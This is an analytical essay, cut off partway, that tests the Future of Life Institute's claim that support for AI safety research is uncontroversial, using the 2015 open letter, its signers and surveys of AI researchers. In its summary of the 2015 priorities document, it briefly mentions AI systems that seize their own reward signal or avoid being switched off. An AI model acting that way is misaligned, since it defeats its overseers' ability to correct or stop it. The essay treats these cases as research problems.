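# Is support for AI safety research uncontroversial? Testing the Future of Life Institute's claim

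## What the claim says and how to test it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded it in spring 2014 with Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna (then a graduate student at Harvard) and Jaan Tallinn (a founder of Skype). Tegmark now chairs FLI and Aguirre runs it, according to its *Our people* page. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is a popular book about what may happen once machines surpass human intelligence at every task. Part of its first chapter covers common misconceptions about AI, and FLI's website has almost the same text on a page titled *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* (the "myths page").

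The list includes the misconception that supporting AI safety research is "hugely controversial". AI safety research is aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, not at making them more capable. People who agree with FLI on this usually cite its January 2015 open letter, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (the 2015 letter), which they say thousands of AI researchers signed.

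FLI has a stake in the answer because, when it reports that AI safety research is not very controversial, it is also reporting its own success. About thirty people came to its first meeting, in March 2014, and by Tegmark's account they broadly agreed that the first major goal should be to help make such research mainstream.

### The wording

FLI first dismisses the idea that only luddites worry about AI, then answers the supposed controversy over safety research in one sentence. It argues that people can support a "modest investment" in this research without believing that the risks are high. They need only think the risks "non-negligible", just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. A second paragraph partly blames the press, because frightening stories sell and two people who know each other's views only from media quotes will probably think they disagree more than they do.

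The word "hugely" makes FLI's claim fairly weak, since a subject can divide people without being hugely controversial. Tegmark goes further elsewhere in the same chapter, where a photo caption asserts "broad consensus that AI-safety research is needed". If a large minority of researchers were opposed, the caption would be false, but FLI's claim might still be true. Yet Tegmark also twice calls the topic of a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico "controversial" in that chapter, when he describes how FLI got AI researchers to attend.

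These statements are consistent if people disputed the risk but not the research, which seems to be Tegmark's view. In the interview published as Davey's *Transcript* (2017), he said the world's leading AI researchers "totally disagree" about when superhuman AI will arrive, if ever, and what will happen afterwards. He still argued for funding safety research, because answers that people need in thirty years may take thirty years to find.

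But FLI's one-sentence argument is about what people would have reason to support, and it contains no evidence of what anyone actually thinks. People can fail to follow a good argument, and they can support research for reasons unrelated to insurance. Showing that the argument is sound or faulty therefore wouldn't show whether support is controversial.

FLI gives two examples for its point about the press. A sceptic who reads about Bill Gates in a British tabloid may think Gates expects superintelligence soon. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars, and someone who knows only that remark may think he does not care about safety. FLI replies that Ng does care, but puts short-term problems first because he expects advanced AI later.

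Journalists at the time gave more examples. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the 2015 letter and its research document "remarkably even-handed" and contrasted them with alarmed headlines from CNET and BBC News. Scott Alexander's blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) complained of the opposite distortion, in which articles, including one in Popular Science, quoted the same few sceptics to show that real AI researchers were not worried. Both kinds of coverage made the two sides look further apart than they were. These examples are hand-picked, however, so they don't show how common such coverage was.

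### The insurance argument

FLI gives no figures, so this example uses invented ones. A house is worth $400,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. The expected loss is 0.001 × $400,000, or $400 a year. An insurer charges $500. The owner pays more than the expected loss because losing the house would be ruinous and losing $500 would not. The owner can make this choice without believing that a fire is likely. If the chance were 1 in a million, the expected loss would be 40 cents, and paying $500 would look unreasonable even though the chance was still above zero. "Non-negligible" therefore means large enough to justify the price, not above some fixed probability.

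The analogy holds so far. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom newspapers often quoted as a sceptic, made the same point in a radio interview that Alexander reproduces. He said the stakes were high enough that even a small chance of such scenarios made it worth "investing time and effort to be proactive".

The insurance analogy fails because safety research has no payout. The insurer contractually owes the owner $400,000 after the fire, but nobody owes humanity anything after a catastrophe, so research helps only if it makes the catastrophe less likely or less bad. In that respect it is closer to a sprinkler system. A sprinkler that costs $100 a year is worth buying if it halves the expected loss of $400 a year, which saves $200, but not if it cuts that loss by only a tenth, which saves $40. FLI assumes, without saying so, that the research lowers the risk.

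It also assumes that the total downside is small. Ng told Tegmark that concern about AI risk might do harm by distracting people and slowing progress in the field. Anyone who believes that will count the lost progress as a downside, in addition to the money spent.

The money must also have no better use. Suppose new wiring also costs $100 a year and removes 80% of the expected loss. The owner should buy the wiring first, which leaves an expected loss of $80. A sprinkler that halves the remainder now saves only $40, less than its $100 cost. A critic who would rather spend the money on some other danger can reason the same way without denying the risk from AI.

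The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, wrote a version of the argument that puts the missing premise back. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's future. If *s* is the share of income that a society should spend on reducing it, then in Jones's model

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

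Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses 0.01 as a low guess, and he assumes a 1% risk of extinction over two decades. The value of life is what the rest of an average American's life is worth, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million and consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which means spending about 1.8% of GDP.

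If spending does nothing to reduce the risk, the best amount to spend is zero, however large the risk. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the unknowns. According to a Stanford summary by Gilson (2026), the best amount averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, but in about a third of the scenarios it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending did not work.

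This only partly helps FLI's case. Jones assumed that the spending would be effective and did not measure it, so the premise that FLI left out is still a guess. Where the argument does hold, it supports much more than a modest investment. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. When the charity evaluator GiveWell looked at the field in 2015, the main gift it reported in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* was $10 million from Elon Musk to FLI for research grants. Someone who accepts the insurance argument because the cost is low may therefore have accepted a case for very high spending.

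Critics do dispute the unstated premises. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) defended a minimal version of the case, that "high-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research". A reader objected in the comments that safety research already gets massive funding and that most of it has no measurable effect on the risk, because nobody can study a dangerous technology that does not exist yet.

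The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) argued that one reason to start research early was to get "a better sense of how much early progress is actually possible". That is a decent case for funding a little research to see what comes of it, which is all that "modest" implies, but it does not by itself justify funding a lot.

### Where the 2015 letter comes in

None of this reasoning depends on the letter. FLI's current myths page lists it at the foot, among the recommended references, and does not cite it beside the claim about controversy. Tegmark does not cite it beside the matching passage in *Life 3.0* either. He mentions it some pages earlier, in the story of the Puerto Rico conference, where he says "over eight thousand people" signed it, a wider group than AI researchers.

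FLI's longer page, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, also includes the myths text. The page mentions open letters only to show that famous people and leading AI researchers have voiced concern. FLI may once have published a version that used the letter to support the claim, but neither of two reposts of older versions does this. Futurism's *What is AI?* has no myths section, and a blog's copy, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), stops after the introduction to the myths. The phrase "thousands of AI researchers" comes from Russell and Tegmark's reply to a critic, *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), where it covers two open letters together.

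Among FLI's references, Alexander's post bears more directly on the claim, and FLI lists it as explaining why AI-risk research is "not that controversial". Alexander noticed that sceptics and believers recommended much the same thing: put "a couple of bright people" to work on the early parts of the problem, don't panic, and don't try to ban AI research. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, quoted this on FLI's website the same month and concluded that there was "less controversy than one might expect". This conclusion is an early form of the claim on the myths page, and it rests on a blogger's reading of what prominent people had said. Alexander also acknowledged that the two sides differed seriously over how quickly anyone needed to act.

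### Four things a person might support

The level of agreement depends on what counts as safety research. FLI describes the field broadly, from economics and law to the verification, security and control of AI systems, and its examples include cars, pacemakers and power grids. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) covers a much narrower field, AI existential safety, which aims to prevent AI from posing risks at least comparable in moral weight to human extinction.

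Alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend, falls under both definitions. FLI gives the example of a system that must cut traffic in San Francisco by any means and does so by closing the bridges from 5 to 10 in the morning. Hardly anyone would object to research that keeps a pacemaker working, so the broad definition attracts support that the narrow one might not. FLI relies on the broad definition when it counts Ng as someone who cares about AI safety.

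Support can also attach to four different proposals:

1. **Some safety research.** This is what the "modest investment" on the myths page amounts to.
2. **More safety research than now.** A person can welcome the present effort and still think it large enough, or doubt that more money would help.
3. **Treating extinction risk as a global priority.** This takes a belief that the risk is large compared with other dangers, which is exactly what the insurance argument lets people do without.
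4. **Slowing or halting AI development.** Here the price includes whatever good the delayed systems would have done, and many people back safety research so that development can go on.

FLI once distinguished supporting research from restraining technology. Its *Benefits & Risks* page describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it, and says the best way to win is "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter". FLI has since called for a pause and for a prohibition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* similarly distinguishes the Center's 2023 statement, which was meant to establish a consensus about risk, from FLI's pause letter, which asked for a specific policy. A signature on one such letter is no evidence that the signer supports another.

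### What "not controversial" could mean

The claim could mean that few people object to AI safety research. Testing this means finding out who has argued against it, how many of them there are, and how much standing they have in the field. Signatures on a letter of support are little help, because people who object don't sign.

The claim could mean that most people approve. To test this, someone has to ask a defined group whether they approve and report how many of them answered. A collection of quotes isn't enough. The AI forecaster Katja Grace (2017) observed in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that a good collection can show that worry about AI is no longer a fringe view, but that readers can't tell how opinion is spread among researchers without knowing how many researchers there are in total. Alexander's list has this limit because he chose only eminent researchers who had made strong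 statements about superintelligence or its dangers.

The claim could also mean that people act on their support, in which case the evidence is budgets, jobs, papers and the hours researchers spend on the work. People can approve of safety research without doing any themselves. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, reported for FLI on a symposium at a large machine-learning conference that December, where the speakers argued mostly about when safety work should start and hardly at all about whether it should. Ng told the audience he was "actually glad" that others were studying the ethical side of AI, but said he did not want to spend his own time on it. If every AI researcher had felt as Ng did, they would all have approved of the research without objection, but none of them would have done any.

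## What the 2015 letter's signatures show

The letter came out of FLI's first conference, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 70 researchers attended, according to Popular Science. FLI kept journalists out, and nobody could share another participant's talk or remarks without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a programme covering economics, law and ethics, and how and when people might create human-level AI. One session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself, using each gain to make the next, and soon far exceeds human intelligence.

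Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave one of the opening talks. In his slides, he granted that few AI researchers thought superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was imminent. But he argued that breakthroughs are hard to predict, so people should address the issue now if there was a non-negligible possibility of superintelligence in the medium term.

In February 2015, Bloomberg reported in a story headlined "Is Elon Musk Right About AI? Researchers Don't Think So" that Tegmark had circulated the letter to look for common ground. He was looking for it between people who saw superintelligent AI as an existential risk and people like Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, who thought one-sided coverage of the risks was giving the field a bad name. Tegmark needed a text that both sides could sign, and the letter met that need.

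### What the signers recommended

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is short and mild. The signers recommend "expanded research" to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Their closest approach to a warning is a mention of "potential pitfalls". They don't mention extinction or superintelligence, name a sum of money, or ask anyone to slow down. They did sign up to wanting more of this research than there was in 2015, but "expanded" could mean a little more or a lot more.

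The words "broad consensus" also appear in the letter, but they refer to the steady progress of AI research and its growing effect on society. The signers did not claim a consensus about safety research. Tegmark made that claim two years later, in the photo caption in *Life 3.0*.

A signer had to read the attached priorities document to learn what the research would consist of. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015; Daniel Dewey was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute) gave examples from a very wide range of fields. It began with economics, including which jobs machines will take over first and whether a basic income would help the people who lose them. On law, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, the manufacturers might get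 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. The document also listed privacy and autonomous weapons.

They divided the computer science research into four parts: *verification*, *validity*, *security* and *control*. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification also behaves as people want. Their example of a robot vacuum cleaner shows the difference. If the robot is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, it will keep dumping dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, forever. It would pass verification, because it does clean up as much dirt as possible, but fail on validity, because its owner wanted a clean floor. Security research aims to stop outsiders from manipulating a system, and control research aims to let people correct or stop a system after it has started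 work.

The second half of the document applies the same four headings to systems that might one day outperform people at most mental tasks. The questions become much stranger and include how anyone could verify a system that rewrites its own code, and what would happen if a system took over the signal meant to reward it for good behaviour. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task also has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish the task once it is off. The document calls for research on designs without that tendency.

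Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion come at the very end of this half. Even there, the authors quoted a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers that reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still wanted more work on how complex systems behave. The authors also made the whole long-term half conditional on a non-negligible chance that very capable AI will arrive in the foreseeable future. The home-insurance comparison appears here and concerns the chance that researchers succeed in building such AI, not the chance of a disaster.

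The long-term part is a substantial share of the document, taking up about three of its eight pages of text. But a lawyer who cared about car accidents and a philosopher who feared extinction could both have signed in good faith, because the document covers both subjects. The signatures are therefore evidence of support for safety research in FLI's broad sense, but very weak evidence of support for the narrow field that deals with existential risk.

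### How many signers were AI researchers

When FLI released the letter, nearly all the signatories worked on AI or on its risks. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk counted "over 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers" on 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (CSER, 2015). FLI called them "top AI researchers from industry and academia" in its announcement that day, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015).

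The list then grew more than a hundredfold. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) reported more than 150 "scientists, academics and entrepreneurs" by 12 January. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the letter was reprinted as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in the winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine*, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The text on FLI's page gives "over 8,000 people", and the page's counter showed 11,251 in 2026.

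Anyone could sign the letter. The editor of *AI Magazine* noted that many AAAI Fellows had signed, as had people who gave their occupations as journalist, artist, filmmaker, teacher or health-care professional. The Future of Life Institute says it verifies signatures with email checks, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a staff member. These checks catch fake signatures, but they don't test whether a signer has expertise in AI.

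FLI gives no separate count of researchers for the 2015 letter, but there are separate counts for two later texts. The July 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons had signatures from 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people, according to FLI figures reproduced by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015). The Asilomar principles, a set of AI guidelines from FLI's 2017 conference in California, had signatures from 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. If the 2015 letter had the same proportion of researchers as one of these texts, the number of researchers would be as follows.

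| Share taken from | Researchers / all signers | Share | Applied to 8,000 | Applied to 11,251 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons letter | 2,981 / 20,171 | 14.8% | about 1,180 | about 1,660 |
| Asilomar principles | 1,797 / 5,720 | 31.4% | about 2,510 | about 3,530 |

Perhaps 1,200 to 2,500 of the 8,000 people in FLI's text were AI researchers. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, which is a quarter of the 8,000 or about 18% of the 11,251. With either total, the Asilomar share would give at least 2,000 AI researchers, but the weapons letter's share would give fewer. "Thousands of AI researchers" is therefore possible but not established, and "more than a thousand" would be a safer claim.

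Both shares could easily be wrong for this letter. A ban on killer robots appeals to many people who would never read a letter about research priorities, so 15% may be too low. But the January letter got worldwide press coverage, mostly because of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which will have brought in many lay signers too. The Asilomar principles came two years later, when FLI knew many more researchers, so 31% may be too high. Both counts include people who work on robotics and not on AI. It also isn't clear whether students counted, or whether the signers classified themselves. Checking the full list name by name could settle the matter.

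### The names

The best-known signers are better evidence than the total number of signatures. *AI Magazine* printed the names of the first 110 or so signers in the order they signed. Signers included Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's oldest conferences. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI, also signed. Demis Hassabis and his two DeepMind co-founders signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook. Etzioni signed too, along with the editor in chief of the *Journal of AI Research* and the founder of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

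People with that much standing don't usually sign a letter their colleagues find disreputable. Whatever the other signers' occupations, this list is good evidence that by early 2015 an eminent AI researcher could publicly support safety research, broadly defined, without much damage to their reputation.

The letter's signers aren't a sample of the field. Each of the first ten had either attended the Puerto Rico conference or sat on its organising committee, and more than half of the 110 or so signers appear in the conference photograph. FLI chose whom to invite. Several of these people had also commented on drafts of the priorities document, so they were endorsing something they had helped to make. Rossi joined FLI's scientific advisory board the same month (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*).

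LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni did not sit on the committee and do not appear in the photograph, so the mood of the meeting probably had less influence on their decisions to sign. Two of them have also been ruder about the fear of extinction than any other signers.

### What LeCun and Etzioni agreed to

LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, wrote in February 2016 that an AI apocalypse was "extremely unlikely to happen", and that any risk of one was at least a few decades away. Luke Muehlhauser, another signer and a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduced the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). LeCun had marked it as not really serious, but Muehlhauser took that to cover only the joke at the end, a plan to build a specialised AI to destroy any evil general one. By 2024 LeCun was calling the worry "complete B.S." (Ha, 2024, *Meta's Yann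 LeCun says worries about AI's existential threat are 'complete B.S.'*).

He disagreed with Russell, also a signer, about the central argument for extinction risk. Russell, whom Muehlhauser quoted in reply, argued that if an AI system controls *n* quantities but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, the system will often push the rest to extreme values. Nothing in its objective counts against doing so, and it may get a slightly better score that way. For example, a controller that runs a factory for maximum output, with no term in its objective for the river next door, may poison the river without any malice. If people need the neglected quantity to stay alive, and the system is powerful enough, the omission could kill everyone.

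LeCun said he understood this perfectly well. In an exchange reproduced by the French site Parlons Futur, he replied that it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". The two disagree about how easy it is to leave something important out. Russell thinks competent people will routinely do it, because nobody can write down everything they care about. LeCun thinks the disaster would take gross negligence, comparable to selling a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes.

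Both positions are compatible with the letter. In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that learning to build safe AI would take some time, as it did with aeroplanes that don't crash, and that the reason to do it was reliability, not the threat of a robot takeover. That view gave him good reason to sign a letter saying that AI systems "must do what we want them to do".

Etzioni's case is similar. He had called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", as reported in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). One of his institute's aims was to counter messages from Hollywood and other researchers that AI could menace humanity, according to the *Scientific American* article quoted in Boing Boing's *Artificial intelligence won't destroy the human race anytime soon* (2016). Yet the priorities document supports safety research by quoting an earlier paper in which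 he and Daniel Weld warned that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Someone who wants AI to succeed has a commercial reason to want it safe, whether or not they fear extinction.

Other signers held the same mixture of views. Stauth (2015) reported in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* that Dietterich welcomed Musk's $10 million gift for safety research as support for needed work, but thought mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks were more realistic dangers than machines running amok. According to Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), Bengio and the two founders of the startup Vicarious were not worried about superintelligence either. The writer clearly thought the worry was silly, but he said he had picked his interviewees for their research, not their opinions.

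Bart Selman of Cornell helped to organise the conference and gave feedback on the priorities document, but he told Popular Science that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us", and that one purpose of the letter was to calm the hysteria in the press. He thought "a few people" should work on defining the problem. When Musk announced his gift, the magazine added an update admitting that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. FLI and some of the signers evidently wanted different things from the letter.

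Of the letter's signers, these prominent sceptics best support the claim on FLI's myths page that people can back the research without thinking the risks are high. A signature from Bostrom or Yudkowsky could not show this, because both had spent years warning about superintelligence. FLI's Conn also wrote that few AI researchers were worried about AI safety at the start of 2015, when the first signatures came in.

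Tegmark got the signatories' agreement partly by choosing words that avoided their dispute, so the signatures can't show agreement about anything more specific than the letter's wording. LeCun wanted reliable machines, Selman wanted a few people working on the superintelligence problem, and Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". If Tegmark had asked them to endorse a large programme of research on preventing extinction, he would surely have lost some of them.

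### The Luddite award

One organisation, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), did object publicly. This Washington technology-policy think tank gives an annual Luddite Award for what it considers the worst anti-technology ideas. Its ten nominees for 2015, which ITIF (2015) published that December, included "alarmists" who "tout an artificial intelligence apocalypse" and, as a separate entry, campaigners for a ban on killer robots. The "alarmists" won the following January with 27% of a public vote.

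In the announcement by ITIF (2016), its president, Robert Atkinson, argued that doomsday talk "spooks policymakers and the public" and so would probably erode support for AI research and adoption. He was criticizing statements by Musk and Hawking, but he was almost admiring of Musk's funding, saying it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in AI research, "including research to ensure that AI is safe".

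On that evidence, ITIF objected to alarm rather than to safety research, but journalists treated the two as the same. The Independent's *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* counted the letter's signatories among the winners, even though the letter contains no alarming sentences. Gizmodo also traced the complaint to FLI's letter and named Bill Gates as a signatory, though he is not on FLI's list of prominent signatories.

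In Russell and Tegmark's reading, Atkinson went further in ITIF's full report, arguing that studying long-term AI safety was unnecessary and might reduce funding for AI. If they read him correctly, he was objecting to part of the research in the priorities document, and his objection was a version of Andrew Ng's worry that concern about AI risk slows the field down. They replied that the aim was to keep AI research going, since an accident that destroyed public confidence would slow it far more than a few safety projects could. They also pointed out that investment in AI had risen to record levels at the height of the debate, citing a billion dollars for the newly founded OpenAI. This is a fair answer to anyone who predicted a collapse in funding, but it doesn't rule out that funding would have risen even faster without the alarm.

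The episode is weak evidence of controversy. ITIF is a policy group, not a body of AI researchers, and the 27% came from an open vote among ten candidates, including a ban on red-light cameras, so it doesn't measure opinion among AI researchers.

Russell and Tegmark applied the phrase "thousands of AI researchers" to the January letter and the autonomous weapons letter together. The weapons letter was signed by 2,981 AI and robotics researchers, almost enough to justify the word "thousands" by itself. But that letter asked governments to ban a class of weapon, and a roboticist could sign it while still thinking that research on keeping superintelligence under control was a waste of money.

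## What surveys of AI researchers show

A roboticist who thinks that research on superintelligence is a waste of money can say so in a survey, but if he declines to sign a petition, nobody counts him. A survey also starts from a list, such as everyone who published at a certain conference, so readers know how many people were asked and how many answered, whereas nobody knows how many AI researchers saw the 2015 letter.

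Surveys can mislead because people who reply may think differently from those who don't, and because small changes in wording can affect the answers. A pollster can also ask about one thing and draw conclusions about another, as Oren Etzioni did in 2016.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

In March 2016 the AAAI sent 193 of its Fellows a single question on Etzioni's behalf: when would we achieve superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it? Eighty Fellows (41%) answered. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), none of them expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

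Stuart Russell was one of the 67.5%, and he was worried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone whether AI was a threat. He had inferred the danger from the predicted dates, treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that logic, they said, people should ignore climate change too. They preferred Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

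Etzioni responded that all three of them wanted data behind claims about AI risk. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He didn't explain how a question about dates could measure a threat. His response rate was far higher than the 4% to 17% of the later surveys, but that doesn't make up for asking the wrong question, and he asked nothing about safety research.

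### Should society prioritise safety research more?

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers directly about safety research. Its latest published results are in Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023, they emailed people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. They offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

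One random group of respondents was asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", with five choices from "much less" to "much more". Of the 1,329 people who answered, 70% chose "more" or "much more". Pillay (2024) wrote in TIME that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", which overlooks the 30% who chose other answers.

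Grace and colleagues defined this as AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", as opposed to improving what the systems can do. They gave four examples:

- making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety
- research on long-term existential risks
- formal verification of AI systems
- "policy research about how to maximize the public benefits of AI"

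The last of these is hardly about risk. The definition is about as broad as FLI's, and a respondent could want more of such research without thinking about extinction. Some respondents also saw a fifth example, about finding and reducing bias in AI models, but it made no detectable difference to their answers.

AI Impacts first asked the question in 2016, with outside collaborators, and repeated it in 2022. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019 and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). NeurIPS and ICML, in the table below, are two major machine-learning conferences.

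| Fieldwork | People invited | Replies (response rate) | Want more priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors from 2015 | (somewhat above 15%) | 47% or 49% |
| September–October 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors from 2018, plus people who took the 2016 survey | 524 (17%) | 68% |
| June–August 2022 | About half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors from 2021 | 738 (17%) | 69% |
| October 2023 | Authors from 2022 at six venues, including NeurIPS and ICML | 2,778 (15%), of whom 1,329 answered this question | 70% |

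For 2016, Zhang and colleagues give 47% and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives 49%, a difference too small to matter. A bigger worry is that Zhang and colleagues changed the definition of AI safety to making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend. They warned that this might explain some of the jump from 2016. But AI Impacts went back to the 2016 wording in 2022 and still got 69%, so most of the rise was probably real.

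The full answers are more informative than the headline figure.

| Society should prioritise it | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% |

The share of researchers who wanted less safety research was already small in 2016, at 13%, and had fallen only slightly by 2022, to 11%. Over the same period, far fewer researchers were content with the current level and far more wanted a big increase. Even those who wanted less may not have objected to all safety research.

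The share of researchers who wanted more safety research rose by only one percentage point between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT and two famous open letters about AI risk came out in that time. Most of the shift in researchers' views had happened by 2019.

### More than now, but not more than other work

This question is easy to say yes to, because respondents didn't have to say what society should do less of or know how much safety research was going on. The amount of safety research may also have grown between 2019 and 2023, in which case a steady 70% means that researchers got more of it and still wanted more.

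Grace and colleagues also asked about alignment, showing respondents Russell's argument about objectives that leave something out. In 2023, 54% called the problem he describes very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those problems.

In the 2022 figures, which AI Impacts published in full, 58% of respondents gave the problem one of the top two importance ratings, but only 27% thought it more valuable to work on than other AI problems. Another 33% thought it equally valuable, and 40% thought it less valuable.

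These answers are consistent if a problem can be important but too early to work on, which was Andrew Ng's position in 2015. An hour's work may also achieve less on a hard problem than on an easy one. The priority question covered more than alignment as Russell describes it, so a researcher could want much more work on interpretability and still think that Russell's problem can wait. The 70% figure is therefore a poor measure of support for the narrow field that deals with existential risk.

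It is an even worse guide to support for slowing AI down, the last of the four proposals. Asked in 2023 what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% of respondents preferred a slower one, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. If 70% want more safety research and only 35% want AI to slow down, then at least half of the people who want more safety research don't want a slowdown. (Different random groups may have answered the two questions, so the sum is approximate.)

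### Supporters who doubt the danger

FLI argued that people can support the research without thinking the risks are high. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about both support and risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) took part. The paper is from January 2025 and does not give the survey dates.

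Among these experts, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and only 17% agreed that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time". Yet 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least 20% of the sample must have thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, which is the combination of views FLI had in mind.

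The surveys by AI Impacts had similar results. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at zero. Only 11% of respondents wanted less safety research, so more than half of that quarter must have wanted the same amount or more. In 2023, 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

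Field's sample is small, and about 9% of respondents worked on AI safety. Most of these safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. But they don't seem to account for the main result. Academics' average agreement that researchers should be concerned was 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost the same as the 3.92 for all respondents. People in industry disagreed more strongly than the safety researchers did with the idea that safety work wastes time, although only 18 respondents worked in industry.

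Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. Some 63% of the experts had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term better were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation). The causation could also run the other way, because people who think the risks are overstated have less reason to read about them. Familiarity with the term was almost uncorrelated (0.09) with thinking that researchers should be concerned.

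### The one thing that worries them most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a University College London team, with a result that seems at first to count against FLI's claim. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the team surveyed people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. They invited 99,516 people, and 7,595 started the survey, which gives the reported response rate of 7.6%. They analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited.

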